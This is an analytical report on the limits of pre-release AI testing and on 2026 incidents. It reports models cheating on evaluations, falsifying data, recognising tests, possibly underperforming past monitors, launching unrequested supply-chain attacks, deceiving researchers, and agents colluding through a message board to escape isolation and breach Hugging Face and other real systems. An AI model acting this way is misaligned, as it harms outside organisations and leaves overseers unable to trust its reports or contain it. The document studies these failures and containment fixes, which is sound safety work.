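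How far it falls short depends on the *detection rate*, r(u), which describes how good the tests are at catching a danger around level u. The estimate is x or lower only if every test between x and y misses:

chance that the estimate is x or lower = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from x to y

If the detection rate is k at every level, this becomes exp(−k(y − x)), and the average shortfall settles at about 1/k. Doubling the detection rate therefore halves the average gap between the estimate and the truth.

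The table shows one of their examples, with illustrative numbers. The company wants to know when its systems cross a danger threshold at level 5, and the systems keep improving until they reach level 10.

| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Chance of never noticing that a system crossed level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% |
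| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% |

In the last two rows, the testers have run out of hard tests. This does limited damage if their tests just above the threshold are good, but if those tests are mediocre, the chance of missing a system crossing the threshold rises from 8% to 41%. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance of missing it is over 80% however good the easier tests are. Putting all the effort into the hardest tests doesn't work either, because the testers then have little idea how dangerous systems are until one is past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between the hardest tests and tests near the current estimate.

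Testing frequency also matters, because results go out of date as systems improve. At AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks, a three-month-old result understates the current best by a factor of about 1.6, and a six-month-old result by a factor of 2.4. But frequent testing takes staff away from building better tests. Anthropic made this trade-off when it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six.

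Nobody has measured the detection rate of a real set of tests, so a company can't use the formula to calculate its own shortfall. The formula probably also underestimates the chance that every test misses, because it assumes that misses are independent. If the tests all use the same poor scaffolding, they will tend to miss together.

### Behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses

A short test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. A tester who runs the model 1,000 times has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance.

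If a model doesn't fail in 1,000 test runs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3% (by rule of thumb, three divided by the number of runs). The test can't rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, which would happen about 120,000 times a week if people used the model 1.2 billion times a week. It also can't rule out a rate just below 0.3%, which would mean more than three million failures a week.

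When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any falsified labels.

Apollo had three days in total, in which it also did 20,000 control runs of the same task. So the number of runs depends less on the number of days than on how many requests the developer allows. A tester with three days and a low rate limit could not have found this result.

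OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming tool, and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor found no cases of the highest severity, so the rule of three puts their rate below about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence.

That limit holds only for tasks like these, and only if the monitor detects the behaviour when it occurs. OpenAI considers the simulation a better guide to risk inside the company than to risk among the public. The calculation is also valid only if the test runs are a fair sample of real use. If a behaviour appears only in an unusual situation that the tests never include, more runs will not reveal it.

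### Later methods and larger budgets

A model can become more capable after its release without being changed. The classic case is *chain-of-thought prompting*. In 2022 researchers at Google found that large language models solved many more multi-step arithmetic problems when the prompt contained worked examples with the reasoning written out. The method worked on existing models without retraining, so any earlier test of those models had underestimated what a user could get from them. Testers sometimes forgot the method even after it became common knowledge, as Anthropic did in some of its 2024 tests.

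Developers have since built the idea into the models. OpenAI now uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train its reasoning models to think at length before they answer. This has made a test's computing budget much more important, because a model that can reason and use tools for hours may succeed at something it would fail at in minutes. AISI and Irregular found that testers need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. A later AISI study found that raising the usual limits changed the models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

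In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, it would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures, unless the model had used fewer tokens. The median cost was $168, so a criminal could more easily afford one such run than a tester could afford to repeat it across hundreds of tasks and several models.

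Companies also keep adding tools to models after release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's rollout began, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing capabilities, and there is no sign that they made Astra more dangerous. But an outside tester who finished in August had tested the model without them.

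AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after the public began to get access to GPT-6 Astra. The results showed abilities that no earlier AISI range had drawn out. OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity before release, and News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought their findings supported that rating. A company can evidently reach the right classification before anyone has seen the full extent of an ability, but it is harder to choose safeguards of the right strength without knowing that extent.

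### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model's behaviour are useful only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Apollo found references to being tested in Astra's chain of thought in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because of these references and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw, including 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

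More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. In OpenAI's simulation with real employee tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

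This is good evidence that openly expressed awareness of the test didn't produce Astra's advantage, but it doesn't rule out awareness that the model never wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than earlier models and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A chain of thought that doesn't mention being tested is therefore now weaker evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test.

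A model that recognises it is being tested could deliberately do badly on a capability test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it. That finding comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra would do so unprompted.

A model that detects a test can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may be less careful in a setting it treats as fake than it would be with someone's real files.

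### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model *cheats* when it reaches the goal of a test in a way the rules forbid, for instance by finding answers it was not supposed to see. This makes its score hard to interpret. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same way, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

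| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and none of the three scoring methods is clearly right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

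When a test is meant to predict misuse, cheating should not automatically count as success, even though a criminal doesn't care whether a method is fair. Many shortcuts depend on features of the test, such as a stored answer, that a hospital's network would not have. They show that the model is resourceful, but not that it could do the intended task.

METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to judge a model that follows the trend, but the trend would not reveal a sudden jump in ability, which is what tests are most needed to detect.

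AISI had similar trouble in its cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of them, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning, so testers have to check what a model did rather than rely on its own account.

### What was known about GPT-6 Astra on release day

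OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, AISI reported that the model had carried out attacks nobody had asked for while working on difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a *supply-chain attack* against systems outside the task. Such an attack reaches its target through software the target uses. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No real systems were involved, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity.

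AISI tested Astra before release, and OpenAI described the behaviour in the system card on 3 September, although the dates make it look as if AISI discovered the problem after the public had the model. According to the card, the behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card's log of later changes lists none to these results. By 8 September, the software security company Socket had discussed the results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which also points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left them out.

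The later publication gave a rate more than twice as high as the one in the card's account of AISI's test, and added a comparison with older models. Help Net Security doesn't explain the difference in rates. The card's figure comes from 499 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the second set of runs was very small. AISI was still running further experiments when the card came out, and may have changed the test.

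Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's scenario, the opposite of what OpenAI had found in its own tests. After the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test that gives a model extremely hard problems and leaves an unauthorised shortcut within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better behaved, but warned that a rate of zero here did not show that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

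Both results may be accurate. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater capability rather than greater willingness to attack. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, though it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automatic reply. It frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the finding would be much weaker evidence about real networks. AISI could not determine this before release, but thought the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

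Astra's good results on OpenAI's tests are similarly ambiguous. In June, METR said it found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have become better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection. AISI's result shows that Astra's misbehaviour was still detectable, at least by a test that OpenAI had not designed.

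### What longer testing would fix

More time reduces weak elicitation more than any other error. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report, and give low confidence that the model can't do more than they found. A standard assessment, with elicitation designed for the model, takes one to two weeks. The deepest tier, which includes full testing by experts and can include studies of human users, may take several weeks. On this timetable, the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 were enough to run automated tests but not to complete a standard assessment.

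AISI planned to start with quick tests and run more careful ones only if the quick tests found something worrying. This saves time, but if the quick tests miss a problem in the first few days, the careful tests won't be run. AISI called it an open question how well quick tests can substitute for slow ones.

Testing a model on long tasks takes time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Testers can start many runs at once, but if they then find a fault in their scaffolding, three days is not enough time to fix it and repeat the runs. Deadlines can also distort judgement. Bova and colleagues describe how people under time pressure may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend the remaining days justifying the dismissal.

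More testing time would partly solve the problem of cheating. With a few more weeks, METR could perhaps have repaired or replaced the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and recovered some of the missing data, but the next model might still find new ways to cheat.

Extra weeks of testing do little to help when a model recognises tests, because it can recognise the added ones too. Testers need more realistic tests, or a view of how the model behaves when staff use it for ordinary work. Similarly, METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade a company's monitors takes deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release does not provide.

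Testers also can't wait for methods that nobody has invented yet, so AISI suggested in 2024 that they test a model again after release whenever its developer adds significant tools or outsiders find a new way to get more out of it. The hardest failures to find are kinds nobody has seen before. AISI designed its supply-chain test around attacks that earlier models had carried out, and it describes finding failures without such a precedent as an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

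## What does testing first achieve if the capability spreads anyway?

One objection to testing AI models before release is that it only delays both the harm and the benefits. Suppose a company learns from testing that its new model can break into well-defended networks. It can keep the model from the public, but it can't stop another developer from publishing the weights of an equally capable model a few months later. Criminals then get the capability anyway, and in the meantime honest users have gone without a tool that could have written their software or found the flaws in it.

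The falling cost of training makes this objection stronger. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner contrasts restricting the most advanced models, which only a few developers can afford, with restricting a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The second kind of restriction has to cover more people every year, because models with that ability keep getting cheaper to train. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

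Schneier thinks that companies' guardrails will fail in the long term, because people will pass open models around as they once passed around hacking tools. He says that having AI models report malicious requests to the authorities "could buy us a few months at best". In the 2026 tests, even the best open-weight models were months behind the frontier ones, which doesn't support his claim that smaller open models are already as good.

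### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread, but she thinks the months before they do are valuable. She calls this period an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Its length is simple to express:

buffer = date when anyone can use the capability − date when defenders learn of it

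The first date is the day the leading company releases its model without effective safeguards or somebody else releases an equivalent, whichever comes first. Toner supports limited efforts to delay that date, and better forecasts and tests to bring the second date forward. A delay without testing does little good because nobody knows what to prepare for.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of preparation. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft, for instance by keeping false documents on its servers. These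 measures work whichever model the criminal uses, so they still help after the capability has spread.

Programmers can repair many software flaws in days or weeks, but preparing for biological threats could take years. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. She admits that a buffer may be too short for this work. It could also end without warning if somebody finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

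### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In about a month of tests, the model had found thousands of flaws that Anthropic classed as high-severity, in operating systems, web browsers and other software. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and an attacker could have used it to crash many of the machines that run OpenBSD. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that its security skills came from training in programming, reasoning and working autonomously. Without tests, defenders might not have known they had anything to prepare for.

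Anthropic said at the time that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so they could search their own code for flaws. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

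Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of these results yet, because Anthropic won't publish details of a flaw until the patch is widely installed.

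Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and repairs there have been slow. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026), which covers flaws found by any Claude model.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
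|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers patched 532 flaws and received reports of 3,491 more, so the backlog tripled. In May, Anthropic said that it was still early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also said that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, the usual 90 days had passed for the flaws reported in May, so they no longer explained why any of those flaws were unpatched.

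People have to check the reports too. Outside security firms had reviewed one in six of the about 38,000 possible flaws on Anthropic's list in November, and they judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real.

Some security researchers distrust these figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's list of individual flaws showed only 202. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said something about the data was fishy. The list may simply have been out of date, since Anthropic had updated it only twice. By either count, maintainers had repaired only a small share of the flaws.

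Garrity also found that Claude overrated the flaws. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. This makes the discoveries less impressive and the backlog less dangerous than they look.

### Was four months long enough?

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that did about as well as Mythos Preview on a demanding exploit-writing test, came out on 14 August, and anyone could download it two weeks later. Defenders therefore had 143 days from Anthropic's announcement before that skill was openly available. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A defender who had planned around that forecast would have been unprepared in late August.

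In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, though this average may include only the flaws they had already patched. At that rate, a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found and Anthropic reported on 7 April would have had a patch on 21 April. The software's users would then have had 129 days to install the patch before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public.

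At the patching speeds Cyentia measured, owners of Google and Microsoft software would have reached a typical stage of patching by mid-May, but owners of Linux and of SAP's business software would not reach it until autumn 2028. Four months was far too short for systems that people rarely touch, though it was ample for programs that update themselves.

Organisations that are slow to install patches face a further risk. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working exploits. Once attackers have a model that can do this, each patch could help them attack any organisation that hasn't installed it. That organisation might even have been safer if nobody had found the flaw, unless attackers would soon have found it themselves.

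If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without strong safeguards, attackers could have used it while over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The restricted release gave Mozilla and others time to fix their software first. This is good evidence that the delay helped some users, but nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, a nearly comparable model, the same month without any known catastrophe, which is the best evidence that the delay may have been unnecessary. But OpenAI can filter requests to a model it runs itself, and GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Its launch shows at most that the public could safely have a slightly weaker model with safeguards.

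### When does a delay lengthen the buffer?

Withholding a model from the public lengthens the buffer only while nobody else offers an equivalent without effective safeguards. Since late August, withholding Mythos Preview has done little to stop people from getting the skills it shares with GLM-5.3. Withholding it can still protect against misuse of anything it does more reliably than GLM-5.3.

Delaying a model's release may also delay its rivals, because a developer needs access to a model's answers to distil it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both publicly available. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to it. If it is right, releasing stronger models earlier would have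 brought forward the open-weight versions too, and the objection rests on a mistaken assumption that their arrival date is fixed.

The delay is most useful when the company would otherwise publish the weights, because publishing them ends the buffer immediately and permanently. A company can release a hosted model with strong safeguards to the public without ending the buffer, except for people who get past the safeguards.

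A delay helps only if defenders use the time. Anthropic's partners could start searching their code in April, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. By June it had about 200 partners, at most 0.2% of that number. The partners' patches protect many other people, but an organisation outside the partnership with its own old software got little from the delay beyond a warning.

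### GPT-2

OpenAI tried a staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The lab published a small version and held back the largest one, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

By then the delay no longer restricted anyone with the right skills. In August two graduate students at Brown University had published their own version of the full model. When OpenAI released the original, it acknowledged that other organisations had since released larger language models, and said it had kept to its plan so that others would have an example of a complete staged release. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

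OpenAI and outside researchers had used the nine months to study the risks. They built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI thought was too inaccurate to rely on alone. This preparation was modest and probably mattered little, because the danger turned out to be small. OpenAI could not have known that in February, but its worry about what people might do with fluent text rested on far weaker evidence than Anthropic had in 2026. Anthropic had a list of real flaws in software that people were using.

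### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but kept its most advanced cyber abilities for approved users, instead of restricting the whole model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

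This restricts honest users much less than withholding the model would, since they can still use it for everything else. But the protection now depends entirely on the safeguards. In June, Anthropic wrote that to its knowledge no AI developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. Three months later, OpenAI released a more capable model. OpenAI may have solved the problem by then, or it may have accepted more risk. We can't tell which from AISI's published attack results, because AISI had switched off the filters.

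OpenAI has relied on these protections even more since then. In October, less than two months after its first Critical model, it released another model it rates Critical, GPT-6.1 Terra, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the model has the same protections as Astra and costs $1 per million input tokens. OpenAI is selling it for routine office work, and gives typing invoices into accounting software as an example. If someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards, they will have a cheap model to use it on.

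### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

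The objection that capabilities spread anyway hardly applies to OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. A criminal can use a rival's open-weight model to attack a hospital, so withholding one model may not protect the hospital. But if the danger is that Astra would misuse its user's email account, OpenAI can protect that user by not selling it. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He and the other experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision, and two of them wanted independent oversight or regulation so that such choices would not depend on the company alone.

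OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. In November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that subscribers and developers could use it immediately, at 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. A two-month delay is a minor drawback if the fault was serious and OpenAI has fixed it. There is little public evidence that it has, because Bloomberg's account of the launch is mostly about better documents and greater efficiency.

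### Who should get the tool?

When a company restricts a model, it also decides who gets an advantage. Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) complains that "every lab now has a model you can't use". A bank with early access can repair its systems before a smaller competitor knows it has the same flaw. Anthropic sensibly favours organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, but it chose that criterion and judged who met it, and nobody outside the company has to approve the list.

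Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to relying on restricted access. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that society should invest in resilience, its ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attackers have. A model asked to write a marketing email often can't detect whether the user is a fraudster, while an email provider can check the links and the sender's history. They also fear that restrictions will leave a few companies in control of AI, so that a single failure affects everyone.

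The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Restrictions on AI models would be harder to enforce, because nothing needed to build a model of a given ability would stay scarce the way enriched uranium does.

These are strong arguments against restricting a capability forever, and Toner agrees with that conclusion. They are weaker against holding a model back for four months, which needs no inspectors. Resilience also takes time to build, and someone has to learn what the attacks will look like. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing do partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because by the autumn, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably have protected more systems than restricting Mythos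 Preview for another month.

### The trade-off between misuse and use

Anderljung and Hazell call the underlying problem the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. Any restriction on what a model can do or who may use it prevents some harmful uses and some good ones. They cite OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which in 2023 would not generate an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

Honest users vastly outnumber criminals, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are honest. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and about 20,000 honest ones, or roughly 210 honest requests for every malicious one. Blocking that many honest requests would be far too much just to prevent junk mail, but well worth it if each malicious request could lead to an attack on a hospital.

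The spread of open-weight models makes the filter less worthwhile. If 80 of the 95 blocked criminals can now get the same help from a downloaded model, the filter prevents only 15 misuses and still blocks 20,000 honest requests, about 1,330 for each misuse it prevents. A restriction that was clearly worth having in April may no longer be worth having in September, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed. Companies should review such restrictions whenever a comparable open-weight model appears.

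Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and there is a targeted way to restrict them. Mythos Preview met the first two conditions in April, since it could write exploits for flaws that maintainers had no time to repair. But the restriction was poorly targeted, because Anthropic withheld the whole model, including its ability to do ordinary programming. OpenAI's approach to Astra was more targeted, if its filters work.

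Companies can also reduce the burden on honest users by checking who they are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its public models without some of the safeguards against misuse. A bank's security team can probably prove its credentials easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may find it harder, even though many of the unpatched flaws are in such software.

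## Can testing itself do harm, and is public release still the right moment for it?

Testing a model can itself do harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computers while the companies were testing the models' ability to attack simulated ones. OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the worst incident, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it.

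### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks in exploiting software flaws. Each *agent*, a copy of a model working through a task, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

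Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how the agents behaved. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

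In their written reasoning, the agents showed little interest in Hugging Face itself. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most agents already had the right answers by cheating, but reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject them. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical.

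Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs before the breach and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though the estimate is for the monitors it had in late August.

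OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also isolated its test systems more strongly. These changes did not immediately solve the problem, and in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

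### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the tests ran on the security company Irregular's systems, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open.

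Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used what it collected to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

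Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and four of the six were attempts at the same task. The behaviour was rare, but developers run these tests so often that rare behaviour still occurs.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Rep. Casar's office had already criticised the company in a letter because an April incident, the earliest then known, went undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, which strengthens the criticism.

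Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had reason to think everything they met was simulated. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their task. It acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

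In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% is weak evidence of how they would behave on real networks.

In August AISI reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after AISI had deliberately connected it for a test. METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general claims the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court has not yet examined that number.

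### Why informative tests are dangerous

Switching off a model's safeguards and giving it hard tasks and plenty of time makes a test more informative but an accident more likely. After the July attack, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. But a test under those conditions would reveal much less about what a criminal could do with the safeguards removed.

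Better containment reduces this conflict. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new rules, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should normally keep the test environment off the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They should tell the model explicitly what is off limits and use a monitor that ends a run when the model goes beyond its task. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. The last rule is hard to follow when testing whether a model can find unknown flaws. The checks also take time, and many outside testers have only about a week.

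Cancelling the tests would not have removed the danger, because OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training, in May. Without tests, the company would have had models with the same tendencies and known less about them.

### Does harm still begin at release?

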